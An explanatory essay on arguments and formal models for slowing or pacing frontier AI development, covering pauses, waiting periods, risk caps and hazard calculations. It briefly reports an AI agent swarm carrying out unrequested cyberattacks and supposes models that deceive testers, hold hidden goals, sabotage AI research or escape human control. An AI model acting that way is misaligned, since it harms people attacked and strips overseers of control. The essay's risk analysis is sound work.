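# How Slower AI Development Could Reduce Risk, and What the Evidence Shows

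## What slowing down means and the five ways it might lower risk

Slowing AI development means deliberately limiting how fast companies improve their most capable systems, called frontier models. Supporters fear a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI systems or somebody using one to make a biological weapon, and they expect the danger to shrink if more capable systems arrive later. Some want a pause, a period in which work to improve frontier capabilities stops. Others want pacing, which limits the speed of improvement without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), because they thought that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so.

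The case for delay has to explain what people would do with the extra time, because time alone doesn't protect anyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the question for anyone proposing a pause was always "What would you do with the extra time?" He thinks it had no good answer in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had little to study. Amodei compares doing this research then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

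Two developments in 2026 changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI systems have done so much of the work of building their successors that progress has sped up sharply, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Both are reasons for alarm, but his answer to the question is that time spent studying today's models would be useful, because researchers can learn a great deal from them about how AI goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate too, but his argument is mostly about alignment.

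### The debate of 2022 and 2023

Until late 2022, slowing down AI had received little attention, even among people who expected AI to be dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people around her were enthusiastic about tackling the huge difficulties of technical alignment but treated the difficulties of slowing down as a reason to drop the subject. She counted three things as slowing down: reducing the overall speed of AI development, shifting effort from riskier to safer research, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

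Grace also collected the objections she had heard to slowing down. One was that careful developers would lose an arms race to reckless ones. Others were that faster progress might be smoother, and that safety work might do the most good just before dangerous systems appear. The bluntest was that slowing down is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Grace suspected that some of these objections came from a bad habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

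Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had more than 27,000 signatories by early May. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. Developers would help policymakers set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power and settle who pays for harm, and society would get "a chance to adapt". Much of this work doesn't require experiments on advanced models, so Amodei's objection doesn't apply to it. The length of the pause was the weaker point, because six months is too short to set up a regulator.

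Critics also argued that chips would keep getting cheaper during a pause, so companies could use all the accumulated computing power at once when it ended. Such a stock of unused computing power or ideas is usually called an overhang, and the jump it allows could be more dangerous than the gradual progress it replaced. By the end of 2023, the better contributions to the debate had moved on from whether slowing was good to what it changes besides the date dangerous systems arrive: how long developers work with nearly dangerous systems before they build dangerous ones, how careful the leading developers are, how many rivals follow close behind, and whether those rivals can reach agreements. One measure can improve some of these and worsen others. For example, a careful company that slows down alone delays dangerous systems a little but may let a less careful one take the lead.

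### Forms of slowing and where they add time

In a uniform slowdown, AI reaches every level of capability later and stays there longer. No one can set the speed of progress directly, so proposals limit an input, mainly computing power, or compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that spends 64 percent of its compute on research to make models more capable. They propose cutting that share to 19 percent, using most of the freed compute to serve customers, and raising the share for other research, including safety, from 4 percent to 11 percent. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that such limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

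A pause puts the whole delay at one point in AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could impose a pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. They regard this as a stopgap until better rules exist. But Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

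In a delayed release, a company has built a model but doesn't yet let outsiders use it. The delay can give banks, hospitals, software companies and others extra months to prepare before attackers have the model. But work inside the company doesn't have to slow down, and staff can use the unreleased model to build the next one, so the delay may not postpone the next model.

A waiting period, which is a required interval between building a model and using it to improve later models, closes that gap. Amodei proposes starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested about nine months, partly because a long wait delays the point when a model can sabotage AI research and shape its successor to serve its own goals. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research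 continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a limit on research compute to take effect immediately and a waiting period to have more of its effect in the long run. Politics aside, they would combine the two.

Under a cap on risk, developers may go ahead only when independent assessors find the danger below a threshold, however long that takes. Lifland and colleagues think this is the best regime in principle because a company could speed up by making its systems safer. It would even have a reason to choose a safer training method that was ten times less efficient. They have doubts about the assessors, because estimates of catastrophic risk are subjective and open to abuse by an incompetent or malicious government.

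These forms of slowing down add time at different points, and when the time is added matters as much as how much is added. If a year is added long before dangerous systems exist, legislators can use it if they choose to, but alignment researchers spend it on models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. Some of that year can also be lost later if an overhang lets developers catch up. A year added close to the arrival of dangerous systems gives researchers nearly the right models to study and officials a clearer view of what they are regulating. But commercial pressure is strongest then, the world spends the year with systems that are already risky, and nobody knows in advance when that year will begin. A waiting period after each new model partly avoids this last problem, because it adds weeks wherever on the path that model turns out to be.

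How long a slowdown can last also depends on who slows down. A developer's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival, and a developer acting alone can use that time for safety work without falling behind. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead". A slowdown longer than the lead requires agreement or regulation. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two rival countries. If your country rushes to build superintelligence and the other does not, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If only the other one rushes, it is 60 percent. If neither does, it is 10 percent. Each country then has good reason to hold back as long as the other does. The argument depends on the 10 percent figure, which Carlsmith assumes for the sake of the example. Someone who thinks the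 risk would still be 49 percent if both countries held back will see little point in an agreement.

### Hazard and the endpoint

Stating what delay would have to change takes a little probability. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, about 0.886. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is therefore

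1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.114,

or about 11 percent. The number is not arbitrary. Lifland and colleagues illustrate a cap on risk with a rule that companies must incur "less than 1% existential risk per month", and a world that stayed just under such a limit would run a risk of nearly 11 percent every year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of hazard, state and step. State hazard accumulates for as long as a system of a given capability exists. If criminals can use a certain model to attack power grids, two years of that model are about twice as dangerous as one, other things equal. Step hazard comes with each advance in capability, however fast or slow the advance is. For example, the first model able to deceive its testers is as dangerous if it arrives in November as in March, unless someone improves the tests in the meantime.

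Slowing alone delays the endpoint, the most capable set of systems that anyone eventually builds, without changing what those systems are. If nothing else changes, every step hazard on the way remains, and the state hazard of each intermediate system has longer to accrue. Fewer catastrophes would happen before 2030, say, but only because some would happen later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour will not avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. He is right if only the speed changes, but a slower driver also has longer to notice the edge and brake. The argument for pacing depends on slower AI development bringing some similar benefit.

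A delay also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by one year lowers the risk from AI by about 1 percent and raises the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids, by 0.0001 percent. Nuclear war, at about 1 in 1,000 per century, adds little more. On these figures, waiting lowers risk far more than it raises it. But they leave out the risk that builds up over time from AI systems that already exist, and the 1 percent estimate is itself in dispute.

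### Five channels from extra months to fewer catastrophes

A channel is a way that slower development could lower risk. Five channels recur in the proposals. Each involves several steps and works only if every step does.

Of the five ways, Amodei relies on alignment research. With extra months, researchers run more experiments on models that resemble the dangerous ones and learn how unintended goals arise and how to detect or remove them. Developers build the findings into the next models, and fewer of those models act against human wishes once they can do great damage. This lowers step hazard. Carlsmith argues that at each stage, developers must learn enough to make the next stage's systems safe, which takes time. He expects AI systems to take over much of this research but argues that the time available will still matter. The sharpest disagreement is over safety productivity, which is how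 much a month of this research lowers later hazard. Amodei thinks a year or two could achieve a great deal, while Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years.

Slower AI development could give institutions time to adapt. Legislators could pass laws, and agencies could hire people who understand the technology, before a dangerous model exists. A regulator with the right powers could then stop a reckless training run or force a company to repair a faulty safeguard. The benefit depends on how fast government moves relative to AI. Leicht observes that legislating becomes difficult when new generations of models appear faster than a bill can pass, and that much can go wrong between two quarterly safety reports. But parliaments often act under pressure, and slower development may just give them longer to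 delay.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. Slower progress lengthens the time between the first systems that can cause a small disaster and the first that can cause a large one. More warning shots occur in that time, investigators can work out what happened, and developers can correct the fault before it reaches a more capable model. Amodei fears that a misaligned swarm could go from doing minor damage to taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which leaves little time to investigate, debate the matter publicly and fix the problem. This way of lowering risk depends on harm occurring and on somebody with authority drawing the right lesson from it.

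Giving society more time to absorb AI is a less direct way to lower risk. If AI changes work and public life over ten years instead of three, the shock in any one year is smaller. More people can retrain or retire, firms can reorganise, and voters can learn which images and voices to distrust. This makes catastrophe less likely only if a country under less strain makes fewer desperate decisions and governs dangerous technology better. The signatories of the 2023 open letter had something like this in mind when they asked for institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". This is the longest of the five causal chains, but most of the benefits it might bring would be worth having even if they did nothing to prevent catastrophe.

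Security hardening is the most concrete of the five ways. Defenders use the extra months to find and repair flaws in software, and AI companies use them to protect their models from theft. An attacker using the next model then finds fewer openings, so the state hazard of that model is lower. Leicht gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which defenders may still be struggling to respond to when an equivalent that anyone can download appears. More time between the two releases would let defenders repair more systems. However, attackers get the same extra months and can often use the same models, so the gain depends on defenders working faster than attackers.

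### What a channel has to show

Whether any of these chains holds depends on three questions. The first is whether delay produces more of the protective work. It may not, because a company can spend a waiting period with its whole staff using last season's model to make models more capable. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25 percent, to safety work and to publish that work's code and results, with few exceptions. Carlsmith warns that a restriction strict enough to stop dangerous research could also stop the alignment research it was meant to make time for.

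Counting alignment papers, laws and software repairs shows that people did work, but not whether the work lowered the danger. A thousand alignment papers may leave models as unreliable as before, a law may regulate systems that are already out of date, and customers may never install a software company's repair.

The easiest question to overlook is whether protective work would have happened without the delay, because work done during a delay looks like an effect of it. Companies repair software every month at any speed of AI progress, and a frightening incident can push a government to act within weeks. Suppose a safety team needs 18 months to develop a test. If dangerous models are two years away, the team will finish in time anyway, and an extra year makes no difference to that test. If dangerous models are one year away, the team needs the extra year to finish before developers need the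 test.

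## Formal models of when delay lowers total risk

Economists and philosophers have written equations that weigh the safety research done in an extra year of delay against the dangers people face during that year. The equations are useful for seeing what determines whether delay lowers total risk, but most of their inputs are guesses.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a minimalist model from 2021 of when to launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In the model, people can choose any year for the launch, which either kills everyone or succeeds. A successful launch ends all other threats to humanity. Until then, the risk of some other catastrophe stays the same from year to year.

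The chance of a good outcome is the chance of lasting until the launch multiplied by the chance of surviving it. Waiting another year lowers the chance of lasting that long by the background hazard. It also raises the chance of surviving the launch, because of the year's safety research. So people should wait for as long as

yearly fall in launch risk ÷ chance of surviving the launch > background hazard

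and launch when the two sides are equal.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth every year, to 18 percent, then 16.2 percent. The first year's drop is 2 percentage points. Dividing that by the 80 percent chance of a safe launch now gives 2.5 percent, which is roughly the annual background hazard at which waiting a year stops helping. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is clearly worth it and stays so for about 30 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 percent. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to about 96 percent. If the background hazard is 2.5 percent a year, there is hardly any reason to wait, and waiting 30 years anyway would cut the chance of a good outcome to about 47 percent.

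People who disagree about delay may be assuming different background hazards. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own hazard at 1 percent a year. With the same rate of safety progress, it would launch once the risk had fallen to about 9 percent, whereas humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the initial launch risk at 50 percent, so a yearly fall of one percentage point makes the left side of the rule 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2 percent. That is far above the paper's own figures for other dangers, but below 2.5 percent.

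### Counting the people who die in the meantime

Bostrom builds his paper on the chance that a person now alive will die in a given year. This is about 2.5 percent, since the average person has roughly 40 years left and 1 ÷ 40 is 0.025. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, considering only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases. People would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today and live for about 1,400 years on average.

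Suppose the only options are to launch now or never, and success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching then gives people more expected years of life whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption about longevity. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

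When waiting is also an option, Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the launch risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

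| Launch risk falls each year by | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 5% | launch now | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, as the middle column shows. If research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk every year, little risk is left to remove after two years. If it removes only 1 percent, a year of waiting lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of the people who might have benefited die. Delays are longest at intermediate rates, where research lowers risk fast enough to justify waiting but still needs a long time to do so.

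Bostrom tries many variations, which change the best launch date but not this pattern. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year gives less weight to the centuries after a launch, so for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best delay grows from about eight months to 2.6 years. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also lengthens the best delay, while the prospect of a much better life after launch shortens it. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would greatly reduce what people lose by waiting. He thinks launching in 50 years might make sense if people knew that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years.

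### The case for a late pause

The pace of safety research will probably vary over time. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so researchers can study only its precursors. In the second, somebody has built AGI but holds it back, so researchers can probe the real system, run it under restrictions and use it as an assistant. In this second phase, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

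On that schedule, the best time for a pause is just after AGI exists, and the best length is usually a few months to a few years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even better to reach AGI sooner than by default, because the productive period then starts earlier. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also thinks research becomes productive once there are suitable models to study, but he wants the extra time before models reach critical capabilities, while Bostrom wants most of it afterwards.

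Bostrom also models a pause in which tests can reveal how dangerous a finished system is. The true risk at the start of the pause may be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time they have lowered it by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. This supports testing during any delay, provided the decision-maker is willing to act on a failure.

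He lists more than a dozen ways in which a real pause could backfire. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security could push development into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He worries least about a front-runner that pauses alone and uses up its lead, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months.

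### Objections to Bostrom's premises

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He is dismayed that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, now counts only people alive today. He also objects that the calculation ignores what those people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström argues that nobody should take such a gamble on everyone's behalf unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees to it.

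Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström sees this as denying responsibility, because Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of background hazard. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival will use a figure closer to 0.1 percent than to 2.5 percent. With the 20 percent launch risk above, that person would wait decades, while Bostrom would wait months. His short delays therefore follow largely from his choice to count ordinary deaths. People who reject his ethics can still accept his argument that research goes fastest once the real system exists.

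### What a month's pause is worth

In Bostrom's main model, the danger of waiting comes from disease and old age. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the danger from AI systems that already exist. The paper models an AI company during the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The main figures come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan also assumes that the company's compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

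Gan adds up the hazard over all the months. The resulting cumulative hazard, H, gives a probability of catastrophe of

P = 1 − e^(−H),

so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386. Without any safety research, H is the sum of a state part and a step part:

- State part: the monthly hazard at each level of capability × the months spent at that level, added up over all levels.
- Step part: the hazard of each advance in capability, added up over all advances.

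Slower development adds months but no advances, so without new safety knowledge it raises the total.

Safety research can reverse this. In Gan's model it builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard, in the same proportion, for every later system. At the company's usual level of spending, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Suppose the company pauses capability research for a month and afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway. The cumulative hazard it avoids is

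value of a month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

At the start of the period, a month of delay adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge, and the hazard still ahead is 1.386. The existing system is not yet very dangerous, so waiting adds only 0.00235 to the hazard. The value of the month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

The same reasoning applies to a 12-month pause, although each extra month removes less hazard than the one before. Twelve months of research multiply all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or about 0.356, which reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. Using the existing system during that year adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.511), or about 40 percent, down from 75 percent. In this model, delay can help even though the company reaches the same levels of capability a year later, because developers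 know more by then about making its systems safe.

If nobody learns anything during the pause, the first term in the formula disappears and only the exposure is left. A twelve-month pause then adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the cumulative hazard, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to nearly 76 percent. This assumes that the company resumes at its old pace. If compute has accumulated in the meantime, the company may catch up faster, which could raise or lower the risk.

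A pause in which nothing is learned does little harm at the start, because the existing system is fairly safe. Near the end of the period, one month of such a pause would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Gradual slowing has a similar problem. One rule Gan examines cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes the company do its capability research with the models it had 21 months earlier, much like a very long waiting period. It raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the existing systems are most dangerous.

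### Where the 40 percent comes from

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent because Gan fitted the model to give 40 percent. Lifland and colleagues had judged that a regime of independent risk assessment would lower the risk to about that level. Gan assumed that this regime was equivalent to the pause, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have the same effect, which came to 8.3 percent a month. The model's output is therefore no evidence that the research works.

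Gan says that the figures are not estimates and that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The outcome is very sensitive to that productivity. If the risk at full speed is still 75 percent but research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the same one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent. If research is a tenth as productive, the pause lowers it only to 72 percent.

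### When to start a pause

With constant productivity, a month of delay is worth more early than late. At the company's usual level of safety spending, the value of a month falls from 0.117 at the start to below zero by month 15.9. By then, staying at the existing system is dangerous, and there is little later hazard for new knowledge to reduce.

But later research may be better, as Bostrom expects, and lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its compute from capability research to safety research. The company learns about twice as fast as usual during the pause, so risk falls more than in the earlier example. In each row of the table, the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

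| Productivity of safety research by month 18 | Early knowledge still useful by then | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
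| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause is worthwhile only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains about 3 percentage points. A company that didn't know which row described its situation would lose little by pausing immediately, but could lose far more by starting very late.

The two models describe different pauses, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. Bostrom's pause begins when developers have a finished system they have not yet deployed, and he expects progress to jump when they start studying it. In Gan's model, the company pauses with a system that is already in use, and the later the pause starts, the more dangerous that system is. A late pause therefore loses much of its advantage if developers can't contain the finished system while they study it.

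### Keeping both a ceiling and a deadline

Advocates of pacing often want to promise that the monthly hazard will stay under a ceiling and that the delay will be too short for a rival to take the lead. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises. In the example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

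Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all the company's compute, they could halve it once every 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is 0.57, research that is only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes would take up all the available time. If it is any less productive, no rule can satisfy both promises.

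In practice the company also needs compute to build anything, so 57 percent is a minimum. Gan describes one policy that succeeds when productivity is 69 percent or above. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of it for capability research and can devote the rest to safety. At 69 percent productivity, this leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers would also have no service for 30 months, which a company seems unlikely to accept voluntarily. It is not known whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent.

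A regulator could keep the ceiling on risk and drop the deadline. Under one way of enforcing the ceiling, the delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Lifland and colleagues think a rival could catch up in about a year, so the ceiling may last only as long as rivals accept a similar one.

### Learning whether to go on

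The company in Gan's model always builds the final system. If people are unsure how dangerous a technology is, delay can also help by giving them a chance to learn that they should stop. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to bring benefits worth 100 or do harm worth 60, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Introducing it now is worth 20 on average. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 90 but reveal which kind of technology it is. People would then introduce it only if it was beneficial, so waiting is worth half of 90, or 45, even though the technology itself is no safer.

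Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by waiting, and place Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) among the models that rely on it. In other models, people learn by doing. They discover a technology's effects only by developing it further or using it more widely, so a pause would teach them nothing. The model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) has no learning by waiting, and a good policy in it is a fixed tax on research up to a hard limit on how far the research may go.

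Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator, but it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's.

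Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and it changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets it at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company that goes slower than the limit does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Because the company has less reason for caution than society, its restraint also benefits society. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

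The result favours pacing that responds to evidence over a pause of fixed length. It doesn't establish that AI development should be slower than it is now, since the limit could be quite loose if the evidence were reassuring. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can also include protective work, represented as a chance in each period that safety research or new institutions make a dangerous technology safe. They assume this is harder once the technology operates at a large scale. Waiting then has a second benefit, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

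### Whether faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, challenge the idea that people who care about the long term should want slower technological progress. They begin with state hazard, where the total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level of technology. Suppose the world faces a hazard of 0.5 percent a year until it reaches a safer level. If that takes 100 years, the chance of catastrophe along the way is 39 percent. At twice the speed, it takes 50 years and the chance is 22 percent. If progress stops permanently halfway, the yearly hazard continues and catastrophe is eventually certain.

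Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth brings forward the time when society chooses to pay for low risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

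These arguments work only if a sufficiently safe future is within reach. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The arguments are also weaker for step hazard, which speed alone does not change. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, and drawing faster doesn't change how many are black. Faster progress can raise total risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed, for example because running several risky experiments at once is worse than running them in sequence.

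The most important exception for AI is that faster progress can raise total risk if safety measures follow a schedule that doesn't depend on technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this exception, though their strongest results assume that an ideal government adjusts its precautions as technology advances. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a risk factor that shrinks over time as (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

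People who want to pace AI believe that safety researchers and legislators need a certain amount of time, however fast AI companies move. This belief would be wrong if better AI sped up safety work as much as everything else. Protection would then keep pace with the technology, and delay would mostly add months of exposure to risk.

Slowing AI is also different from slowing technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they mean an acceleration that favours no sector, so someone can agree with them about growth as a whole and still think that AI should advance more slowly than medicine or pandemic defences. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter raised an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits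 more from extra computing power. If so, faster general growth would bring unsafe AI forward by more than safe AI.

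## Arguments over whether delay helps if the same systems are built in the end

In the formal models, a year's delay in which nobody learns anything leaves people slightly worse off. Many critics expect a real delay to turn out much the same way. Some think alignment is too hard for a few more years to matter. Others think a rival would take the lead, or that developers would rush through the postponed stages once the delay ended.

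### Equal capabilities, different systems

Delay could reduce risk even if a superintelligence built in 2032 had the same abilities as one built in 2030. The two systems could still have different goals, and their developers could differ in how well they can inspect them. If researchers found a reliable test for hidden goals in 2031, a company finishing its system in 2032 could use the test to reject a deceptive model and train another, while a company that finished in 2030 would already have put the deceptive model to work.

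Amodei thinks the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Developers' choices can certainly affect the risk, but it doesn't follow that one more year would enable them to make it very small.

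Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He thinks safe development also needs progress in safety research and a way to measure risk. He would prefer a standard that applies again at every new level of capability, so that the pace of safety research determines when the endpoint is reached. He warns against imagining a single pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all, after which the race resumes unchanged.

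Delay can also give people the option to stop. Carlsmith calls preparing to stop "building the brakes", and some of that preparation takes time. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), estimates that the technology two countries would need to monitor each other's data centres could be ready in one or two years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI talks with China to prepare such verification.

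A delay too short to solve alignment might still be long enough to prepare a longer one. Larsen and Dean defend their compute cap on these grounds. They expect it to gain about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up a more durable regime. Being able to stop only helps if somebody would actually do it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but that promise doesn't bind its competitors.

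### If alignment is too hard

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody is close to being able to choose a superintelligence's goals. They say that companies train AI systems without understanding how they work inside, and that a system that behaves well while it is weak may behave differently once it is powerful. They also argue that nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it, as engineers in other fields learn from theirs. If they are right, a year or two of extra research would change very little. Their view resembles the case in Gan's model where research is a tenth as productive as assumed and a one-year pause lowers the risk only from 75 to 72 percent.

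The concern that the same systems will be built in the end is an argument for a much longer delay. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the US and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips, and people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

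Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a delay to make some people more intelligent, because they think the alignment problem is too hard for even today's geniuses. Carlsmith expects this approach to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at human speed. Digital copies of human brains could work faster, but he thinks the technology is still far away.

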